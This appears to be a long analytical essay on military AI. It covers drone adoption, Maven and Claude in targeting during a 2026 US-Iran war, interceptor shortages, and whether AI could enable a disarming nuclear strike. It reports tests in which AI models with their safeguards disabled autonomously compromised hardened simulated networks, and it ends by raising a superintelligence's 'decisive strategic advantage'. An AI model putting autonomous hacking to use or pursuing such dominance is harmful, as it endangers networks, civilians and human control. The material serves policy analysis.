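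Buying more drones will not be enough if the armed forces don't know how to use them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in American adoption of AI. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) says the Pentagon needs coordinated changes in doctrine, training, organisation and culture. RAND's report on the four contests similarly suggests that the advantage may go to the side that manages the change best rather than the one with the most advanced algorithms.

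### Why China is building carriers

China put its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, into service in November 2025. It is much larger than the first two and launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults. The Pentagon said in its December 2025 annual report that China aimed to have nine carriers by 2035. China therefore seems to expect carriers to remain useful for decades, even though it knows its own anti-carrier weapons better than anyone else does.

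Sceptics see China's order for six more aircraft carriers as good evidence against the idea that carriers will soon be obsolete. *The Drone and AI Delusion*, by the pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), accuses technologists of mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation". China's order fits that criticism, since a government that expected cheap swarms to sink any carrier would have little reason to buy more.

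Believers can reply that navies often keep buying a weapon for too long. Britain completed its last battleship in 1946, after it was clear that aircraft could easily sink one. China may also want carriers for reasons other than fighting the US Navy, such as intimidating weaker neighbours, protecting shipping in the Indian Ocean, or gaining prestige. A carrier could do all of this even if it couldn't survive near an enemy with good missiles. China's purchases are therefore evidence that carriers have a future, but only weak evidence that they could operate close to Taiwan in a war.

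Carriers may even gain a new role in extending the range of drones. China's *Sichuan*, a large assault ship launched in 2024, has an electromagnetic catapult that can launch uncrewed aircraft. A navy with such ships could use drones in places they could not reach from land, but it would have to protect the ships from the same missiles that threaten carriers.

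## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Scharre writes that US operations against Iran were probably the first significant battlefield use of large language models. A war with Iran is a much easier test for American military AI than a war over Taiwan would be. The United States has the leading AI companies, while Iran had a far weaker air force and no nuclear weapons.

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire on April 8 ended the heaviest bombing. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, and in June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on July 8. Al-Monitor's *Another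 US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes another truce in August and notes that two major diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses. In late November, talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### From a satellite image to a strike

The US military chose many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. Google helped start the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of the system, based largely on Palantir's documents and on demonstrations.

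Before Maven, analysts had to gather information from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said this took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 sources on one map, and the number has since grown. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

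In the demonstrations, a strike on something like a missile launcher goes through these steps:

1. A computer-vision model finds the launcher in a satellite image or drone video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. An analyst checks the label against the other information on the map.
3. The analyst selects the launcher, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
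4. An officer chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or satellites show the result, and the staff decide whether to strike again.

A planned campaign involves more people. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes, planners write the war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for each unit. Maven speeds up some of this work, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

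Anthropic's Claude has been Maven's language model since late 2024. Officers can question Claude in ordinary English, and it can search documents, suggest courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists within minutes of a strike. Both accounts could be right if Claude passes an officer's request to other software that does the ranking.

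It is also unclear how much of Maven's speed comes from the language model. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Nobody has published the measurements behind either figure.

### How much faster it was

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. According to the White House figures in Klare's article, these included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That works out to about 320 targets a day after the first day, a third of the opening rate. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. The later rate may have depended more on the supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets than on how quickly Maven could list targets.

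Comparisons with earlier wars are difficult because a "target" can be one radar or a whole base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if US forces managed half as much in 2003 without Maven, then Maven can't have multiplied the number of possible strikes by ten.

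There is better evidence that Maven reduces the number of staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had about 20 people in its targeting cell. An assessment found that they matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 people. However, no enemy was jamming the corps' sensors or attacking its headquarters during the exercises.

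AI also helped aircrews avoid Iranian fire. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who said AI had cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 167 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that took that long could easily arrive too late.

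### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children, while other reports put it at 170 or more. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records apparently did not show the change, and Central Command did not catch the mistake.

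The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so AI's role in the strike is unknown. Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely the cause than new technology. These officials have an interest in protecting a system that the Pentagon is expanding, but the United States has made this kind of mistake without such AI. In 1999, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on outdated maps and databases.

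Defense One argues that Maven let staff select targets faster than they could check them. On the first day, US forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average, although many people were working at once. The record had been wrong for about ten years, so haste didn't cause the error, but it may explain why nobody noticed it in time. Weighing a doubtful target is the kind of judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected to matter more as prediction became easier.

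AI could also help prevent such errors. Software that recognises missile launchers could compare new images of each target with its record and flag a playground beside a supposed barracks. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

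### Adoption and the dispute with Anthropic

Maven's history partly supports both sides of the argument about slow adoption. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 and did not use it in a war of this size until nine years later. But once the military had a working platform, adding a new kind of AI took much less time. Claude became available on classified networks in November 2024, and US forces were using it against Iran 15 months later.

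The number of Maven users has also grown quickly, from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), doubling about every seven months. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven has been adopted more deeply than chatbots, which a million Pentagon staff have tried, because it has changed how targeting teams work.

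The Pentagon nearly lost Maven's language model, Anthropic's Claude, during the war. While renegotiating a 2025 contract, it asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On March 4, days after the bombing began, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which the government had never done to an American company, according to Vision of Humanity. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and the company went to court.

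The government then found Anthropic's products hard to give up. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove the company's products from all weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, it told the contractors to disregard the order for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which it used to find flaws in the Pentagon's systems.

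A country can therefore have the leading AI companies without its armed forces having secure access to the best models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on "one AI vendor" and couldn't easily switch, because putting a model on classified networks takes a lot of work. The department has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. One official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days. If the Pentagon can do this regularly, getting new models will no longer be the main obstacle to adopting them, though units will still need time to learn what each one gets wrong.

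### Iran's missiles and the cost of stopping them

Iran kept firing while US forces worked through their target lists. According to Scharre, its missiles destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million radar aircraft used to direct air battles, and hit five refuelling tankers and several ground radars. The United States has only 15 E-3s left and won't have a replacement for years. Using satellite images, The Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites.

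Most of Iran's attacks still failed. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes interception rates as high but not perfect, and says the attacks did not diminish US and allied operations. But the defence was expensive. The table uses Scharre's prices to compare three interceptors with the Shahed drones they might shoot down. It includes his usual figure for a Shahed and a lower recent estimate.

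| Interceptor | Price | Cost ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Cost ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 to 1 | 571 to 1 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

These ratios assume that every interceptor hits, so firing two at each drone would double them. They also leave out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A Patriot that saves an E-3 has saved an aircraft worth 75 times the missile's price. The United States is also far richer than Iran and can afford to spend more per shot, at least for a while.

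Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem than paying for them. The official numbers are secret, but CSIS analysts have estimated the stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors left in late July (Stars and Stripes, 2026; bne IntelliNews, *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more*, 2026). THAAD stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than the Patriot does.

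| Interceptor | Before the war | Late July 2026 | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | About 2,330 | 759–827 | 65–67% |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 | 38–48% |

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated a higher number of remaining PAC-3 Patriots, about 1,500, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. Early in the war, Hegseth said that "our munitions are full up", Air Combat Command reported. By August, an official was calling crucial missile stocks "extremely low", according to an ABC News headline (2026).

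The United States received only 172 new Patriots in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, replacing 1,500 would take almost nine years. Production should rise, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will recover in three years or a little more. Cheaper interceptors such as Merops can replace Patriots against drones, but Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, which fly far too fast for a small interceptor to catch.

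AI-assisted targeting can save interceptors if it destroys launchers before they fire. It also uses up attack missiles faster, because a longer list of targets needs more weapons. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the war consumed about a third of US Tomahawk cruise missiles and a similar share of JASSMs, long-range missiles launched from aircraft. According to the paper, the remaining munitions are enough for any plausible course of the war with Iran. The shortage would matter more in a war with China, but The Maritime Executive reports that low stocks also helped make officials reluctant to resume major combat with Iran.

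### War aims and results

According to the Department of War, Cooper told Congress that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days and destroyed 90% of Iran's defence industry. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's director assessed that Iran still had thousands of missiles and drones, Fox News reported. Both statements could be true, since bombing a factory does not destroy the missiles it has already made. The government's aims also went well beyond Cooper's objectives and changed during the war.

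| Aim | Situation by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Destroy Iran's power to attack its neighbours | Much of its arms industry destroyed; attacks continue on a smaller scale |
| Change the government | Khamenei dead, but his son succeeded him and the government survives |
| Keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon | No lasting agreement; talks stalled |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed after the war began | Few tankers pass, and Iran still attacks them |

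Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender in March, but Iran had not given in by July. By then, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The Strait of Hormuz shows why hitting more targets did not bring victory. Suppose Iran had 5,000 weapons that could threaten ships and the United States destroyed 90% of them. The remaining 500 would be enough to attack one tanker a day for more than a year, and shipowners may stay away if even a few ships are hit. To reopen the strait by force, US forces would have to find almost every weapon, including those that Iran hides and never switches on. AI can search images faster, but it can't find a missile in a tunnel if no sensor has detected it.

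These results count against the idea that faster targeting alone lets a country impose its will. They are weaker evidence of how much AI added, because the United States would have been much stronger than Iran even without it, and we can't observe the same war without Maven for comparison. The United States also relied on bombing and a blockade and did not try to occupy Iran. In 1999, 78 days of NATO bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo, but Serbia's leaders could give up a province and stay in power. Iran's leaders had less reason to yield to an enemy that had killed their predecessors and talked of removing them.

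Faster targeting would be more useful when destroying a particular force is enough to achieve the aim. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States would need to find and sink a few hundred ships within days, but it would not need to change the government in Beijing. Staff who can plan strikes in minutes would help a great deal. They would still need sensors that survive Chinese attacks and enough long-range missiles, and the United States will have fewer missiles for several years because of the war with Iran.

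## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

The United States could bomb Iran for weeks without risking an American city, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. China has hundreds, so the United States could not impose its will on China over anything vital without first disarming it. China would likewise have to disarm the United States before it could impose its will.

In their essay for the Belfer Center, Allison and Schmidt wrote that the nuclear arms race reached a plateau once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering an attack, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. They could not identify a similar plateau for AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* discusses one that Schmidt has since helped propose, based on threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. But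 even without a plateau in AI, two countries could race for decades while each could still destroy the other with nuclear weapons. AI would have to break this stalemate to give either of them decisive superiority, and Allison and Schmidt did not argue that it would.

The stalemate depends on each side being able to launch a second strike, so the weapons that matter are those that would survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might affect the stalemate in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Winter-Levy argued that contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on resolve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives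 way on issues it cares enough about.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every defeat. Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A country with better AI might therefore win a limited war against a nuclear power, but it could not safely threaten that power's government or survival unless it could prevent a second strike.

### Why a 99% success rate is not enough

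China publishes no figures for its arsenal, but outside estimates put it at about 600 warheads in early 2025. The United States had about 3,700 available to its forces, with about 1,770 of them deployed. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's deployed force to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

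The two countries protect their nuclear weapons differently. The United States has 400 missiles in underground silos, 14 missile submarines and bombers. China has missiles in silos, six missile submarines, some bombers and many missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places.

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. On average, one launcher survives. The table shows how the chance of destroying every launcher depends on the number of launchers.

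| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A country with a small arsenal is much more exposed than one with hundreds of launchers. Countries can also defend themselves by building more launchers, which doesn't require advanced AI.

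An attacker can improve its odds by firing two warheads at each launcher. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher, two have a 99% chance, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. But if the attacker is wrong about where the launcher is, both warheads will miss.

### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce". Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their arsenals, and recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons. Their argument, as Lieber summarised it, is that more accurate weapons threaten missiles in hardened silos and better sensors threaten those that rely on concealment.

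Accuracy matters more than explosive power against silos because the distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power. Halving a warhead's miss distance therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. AI might improve accuracy further, but silos were already becoming vulnerable without it. AI would contribute mainly by helping to find hidden weapons.

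In the 2019 exchange *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their argument to American missile submarines. This is a serious objection to the idea that China could disarm the United States. China also has too few warheads to do so. Firing two at each of the 400 American silos would take 800, more than its whole arsenal in early 2025, and the submarines would still be at sea. For the next few years, the more realistic question is whether the United States could disarm China.

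### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radio waves, so radar is of little use against a submerged submarine, and navies mostly listen for it instead. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, but currents, temperature and the seabed distort it, and shipping adds noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that two of them, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too weak to mean much separately. Winter-Levy described a system that would use sonar, tiny disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, satellite radar images of wakes and reports from underwater drones. A program might find a pattern in these data that no analyst could see, but it would still need sensors close enough to pick up a signal. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, for example, falls with the cube of the distance, so it is a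 thousand times weaker at ten times the distance.

A sensor that could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away would cover 314 square kilometres, so searching 10 million square miles (about 26 million square kilometres) would take more than 80,000 of them. Chinese submarines mostly stay closer to home. Covering the South China Sea would take about 11,000 sensors with the same range, which is more feasible, but China could destroy or jam them there and use its own sensors to protect its submarines. It could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false detections.

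A temporary advantage has some precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to a complete disarming strike. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

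Missing one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker, because it may carry dozens of warheads. The 37% in the example was for 100 separate launchers, but a submarine's missiles survive or sink together. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of China's six submarines would have only a 53% chance of destroying them all.

### Finding mobile launchers

AI has a better chance of finding missiles carried on trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software.

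A mobile missile launcher can move between the time a satellite spots it and the time a warhead arrives. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 15 minutes to identify it and order a strike, and the missile takes another 15 minutes to arrive from a nearby submarine. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was spotted. If one nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads, because the area to cover is 25 times what one warhead can destroy.

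If AI cut the first 15 minutes to almost nothing, the launcher could travel only 10 kilometres and the attacker would need about 6 warheads for each one. Attacking 100 launchers would then take about 625 warheads instead of 2,500, which is more than the United States had deployed in early 2025. The numbers in this example are invented, and real launchers are easier to find when they have to stay on roads. But the example shows how faster analysis could turn an impossible attack into one that a government might consider.

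The defender can undo much of this gain with simple measures. Doubling the launchers' speed would raise the total from 625 back to 2,500, while adding four convincing decoys per launcher would instead raise it to 3,125. Lalwani also mentioned hanging nets over roads and attacking satellites in a crisis to create gaps in their coverage. China could do all of this without matching American AI. The attacker could avoid the problem by tracking every launcher continuously until the warheads arrived, but it would have to do so despite tunnels, bad weather and attacks on its satellites.

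### AI for the side that hides

Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect AI to help forces hide by means of "fog of war machines", their term for software that plans deception. According to ScienceBlog, such a machine could coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic, move real forces while no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal a real weapon to increase the confusion. Commanders have long used these tactics, but haphazardly, and the famous successes often depended on talented amateurs.

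The phrase comes from a 2019 essay in War on the Rocks. The essay suggested that a country could add artificial flaws to its genuine signals, so that enemy software trained to recognise fakes would misclassify them as fake. Edward Geist, the researcher most closely associated with the idea, is also one of the RAND report's seven authors, so the report is not independent support for his earlier work.

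RAND's mathematical argument is that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is always both fast and exact. Suppose three satellites pass over the same ten identical trucks at different times. To follow each truck, an analyst has to match the trucks in one satellite's pictures to those in the others', and there are about 13 trillion ways to do it. With more trucks, there are soon too many possible matches for any computer to check one by one.

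This limit concerns the hardest cases, so it is weaker than it sounds. Programs solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice by ruling out absurd answers, such as a truck crossing a river without a bridge. To exploit the limit, a country hiding its weapons would have to create hard cases deliberately. The stronger argument against AI finding the weapons is probably that more computing power can't recover information that no sensor has collected.

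Deception can protect a nuclear arsenal without working perfectly. An attacker who correctly identifies 95 of 100 launchers has done very well by ordinary military standards but has still failed to disarm the enemy. Decoys, however, have to fool every sensor watching them, as well as any spies, and a truck that looks like a launcher on camera may weigh too little or give off too little heat. It is therefore uncertain whether AI helps more with hiding launchers or finding them, though the side hiding them can make many more mistakes and still succeed.

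### Disabling command networks by hacking

An attacker might block the order to fire the missiles instead of destroying them. A country's nuclear command, control and communications system detects attacks, helps leaders decide what to do and carries their orders. The American one has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers.

Hacking is potentially more dangerous than a search for launchers because one flaw could affect all of them, making their failures correlated. Suppose all 100 launchers depend on the same network, and an attack on it has a 99% chance of disabling them all. An average of one launcher could still fire, the same as if each had an independent 99% chance of being disabled. But the chance of stopping every launcher rises from 37% to 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases all 100 can fire.

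Defenders can reduce this danger by using networks that do not share flaws. An attacker with an 80% chance of disabling each of four such networks would have a 41% chance of disabling all four, and any network still working could deliver the order. For this reason, nuclear powers already use different radio frequencies and software, and some equipment that is not digital.

Some arrangements for retaliation may not even need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks hacking might be more useful for delaying a response while the attacker destroys submarines and launchers. The attacker would still have to find those weapons,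 with all the difficulties that involves.

### What AI hackers can do

AI has recently become much better at hacking. In April 2026 a model for the first time completed the British AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

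The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a simulated business network with a security design that specialists had reviewed. The testers had not planted a way in, but they had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This matters for judging the danger from ordinary users but not from armed forces, since a government could probably obtain a version without safeguards. The test was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

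A test on real software and hardware gave a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges the company rates as hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

These results show that AI is a serious threat to ordinary networks, but they are weak evidence that it could disable nuclear command systems. A country can keep those systems off the internet, run them on unusual equipment and keep their designs secret. An attacker would also have to disable several of them at once, and might not get a second try as a model does in a test, because a failed attack could be detected and start a war.

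Keeping a system off the internet doesn't fully protect it. The Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges at a site that was not connected to the internet. But its makers probably had detailed knowledge of the equipment, and they only needed to damage some of the centrifuges over several months. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to stop nearly all of the rival's weapons at once.

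China may not be far behind in these tools, since Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in hacking. But six months is a long time at the current pace. Only about eight months passed between the first success against the weak test network and the results on the hardened one. The best models could find flaws that a defender's older models miss, but the defender can search its own systems first, with full access to their code. Defenders can also afford many searches, since GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168.

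RAND's researchers think AI may favour defence in the long run. Attackers currently need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to find. The researchers warn, however, that AI security software can become a target, and that an attacker who takes control of it might gain access to the whole network. *Deception and Detection* (2026) also argues that defence has more to gain from automation, because attacks depend on creative deception. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side, which suggests the question is far from settled.

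Nuclear powers might still be vulnerable in the short run. They replace command systems slowly and would hesitate to let an AI rewrite old software that controls nuclear weapons. So for a few years, attackers could have much better tools while defenders still relied on old code.

### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes for missiles flying between the United States and China. Attackers can also release decoys, such as balloons. There is no air in space to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can be very hard to distinguish from one.

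The American defence against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors, which have succeeded in a little over half of their tests. If each had a 50% chance of hitting and the defenders fired four at each of 11 incoming warheads, they would have a 94% chance of stopping each warhead and about a 50% chance of stopping all 11. Adding three convincing decoys per warhead would leave only one interceptor for each object, and the chance of stopping all 11 warheads would fall to 1 in 2,048.

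AI could help missile defense most by telling warheads from decoys, which would let defenders concentrate their fire on the warheads. But its developers would need data on enemy decoys. A rival can hide its decoys, or make them behave misleadingly during tests it expects the United States to watch.

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still undermine retaliation after a first strike, because it would face only the surviving missiles. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.6%, but on average only five survive. If the attacker can fire four interceptors at each survivor, each with a 50% chance of stopping it, the chance that no warhead gets through rises to about 73%. If three decoys per warhead left enough interceptors for only two shots at each object, that chance would fall to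 about 28%.

This calculation is the best argument for taking missile defence seriously, but it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a software error or all mistake the same decoy for a warhead, the extra shots won't help. The United States would also need years to build a large defence, and China could see it being built and respond by building more missiles. Winter-Levy says that an American system under discussion could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

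A rival could also avoid the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans. A country could hide nuclear weapons on enemy territory before a war, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in 2025 to attack airfields.

### Knowing beforehand that it will work

Even if a disarming strike had a good chance of success, a leader would have to believe in it strongly enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, and nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that it had correctly identified every decoy, including types it had never encountered.

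Suppose the software estimates a 99% chance of success, but there is a one in five chance that the estimate is based on wrong information about China's forces. If the information is wrong, the real chance of success is 20%. The overall chance is then about 83%. Better software would not necessarily help, because the uncertainty is about what China has hidden.

Some scholars think that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent, because a small chance of losing several cities is enough to deter almost any government. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes this position. Others favour damage limitation, the approach American policy has long followed. They argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so weapons that reduce the damage are worth having and make American threats more believable.

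The disagreement is partly about how much risk a government would accept, which AI can't settle. An American president who would not risk five warheads landing on American cities to save Taiwan might risk them if he thought China was about to launch 300. A strike that is far too dangerous as a way to gain supremacy could therefore look reasonable in a crisis.

To coerce China, the United States would also have to convince Chinese leaders that it could find their weapons. They would learn what to change if it showed them how. Keeping the method secret would give them less reason to believe the threat, so a secret ability to track submarines is more useful for starting a war than for winning concessions without one.

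Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could still make a disarming attack possible, and that such an attack could start and end a war within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this unlikely under gradual progress, but they accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. The outcome depends on whether one country can turn better AI into working weapons faster than its rival can adapt. A lead of a few months looks too short to cover an ocean with sensors, but it might be long enough to introduce software that finds launchers in images a country already has. The rival might not notice the change.

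### When the fear is mistaken

China can't inspect American software to learn whether that software can find Chinese missiles. If Chinese leaders believe it can, they may act on that belief even if it is wrong. According to Defense Priorities, some observers worry that a weaker nuclear power would "go early and go massively" in a crisis because it would expect to lose its weapons if it waited.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government expects to suffer 100 units of harm if it attacks first, because the enemy would retaliate. If it waits and is attacked, it expects to suffer 105 units if its weapons survive, and 150 if it loses them and has to surrender as well. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers none. If the government believes its weapons are secure, attacking first looks better only when it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If it believes they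 are vulnerable, the threshold falls to 67%. The threshold depends on what the government believes about its weapons, even if the belief is false.

Fear could also lead to less drastic steps that make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, reducing communication with them and giving lower-ranking officers authority to fire. A country could also plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack, so that enemy warheads would hit empty silos. This would protect its second strike without any new AI, but leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

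## The claim that the first country to superintelligence wins outright

Some people expect AI to advance so fast that a rival would have no time to build decoys, dig tunnels or harden its networks. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all tasks, and then superintelligence, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* defines as "a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields". Its first owner might gain what Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination".

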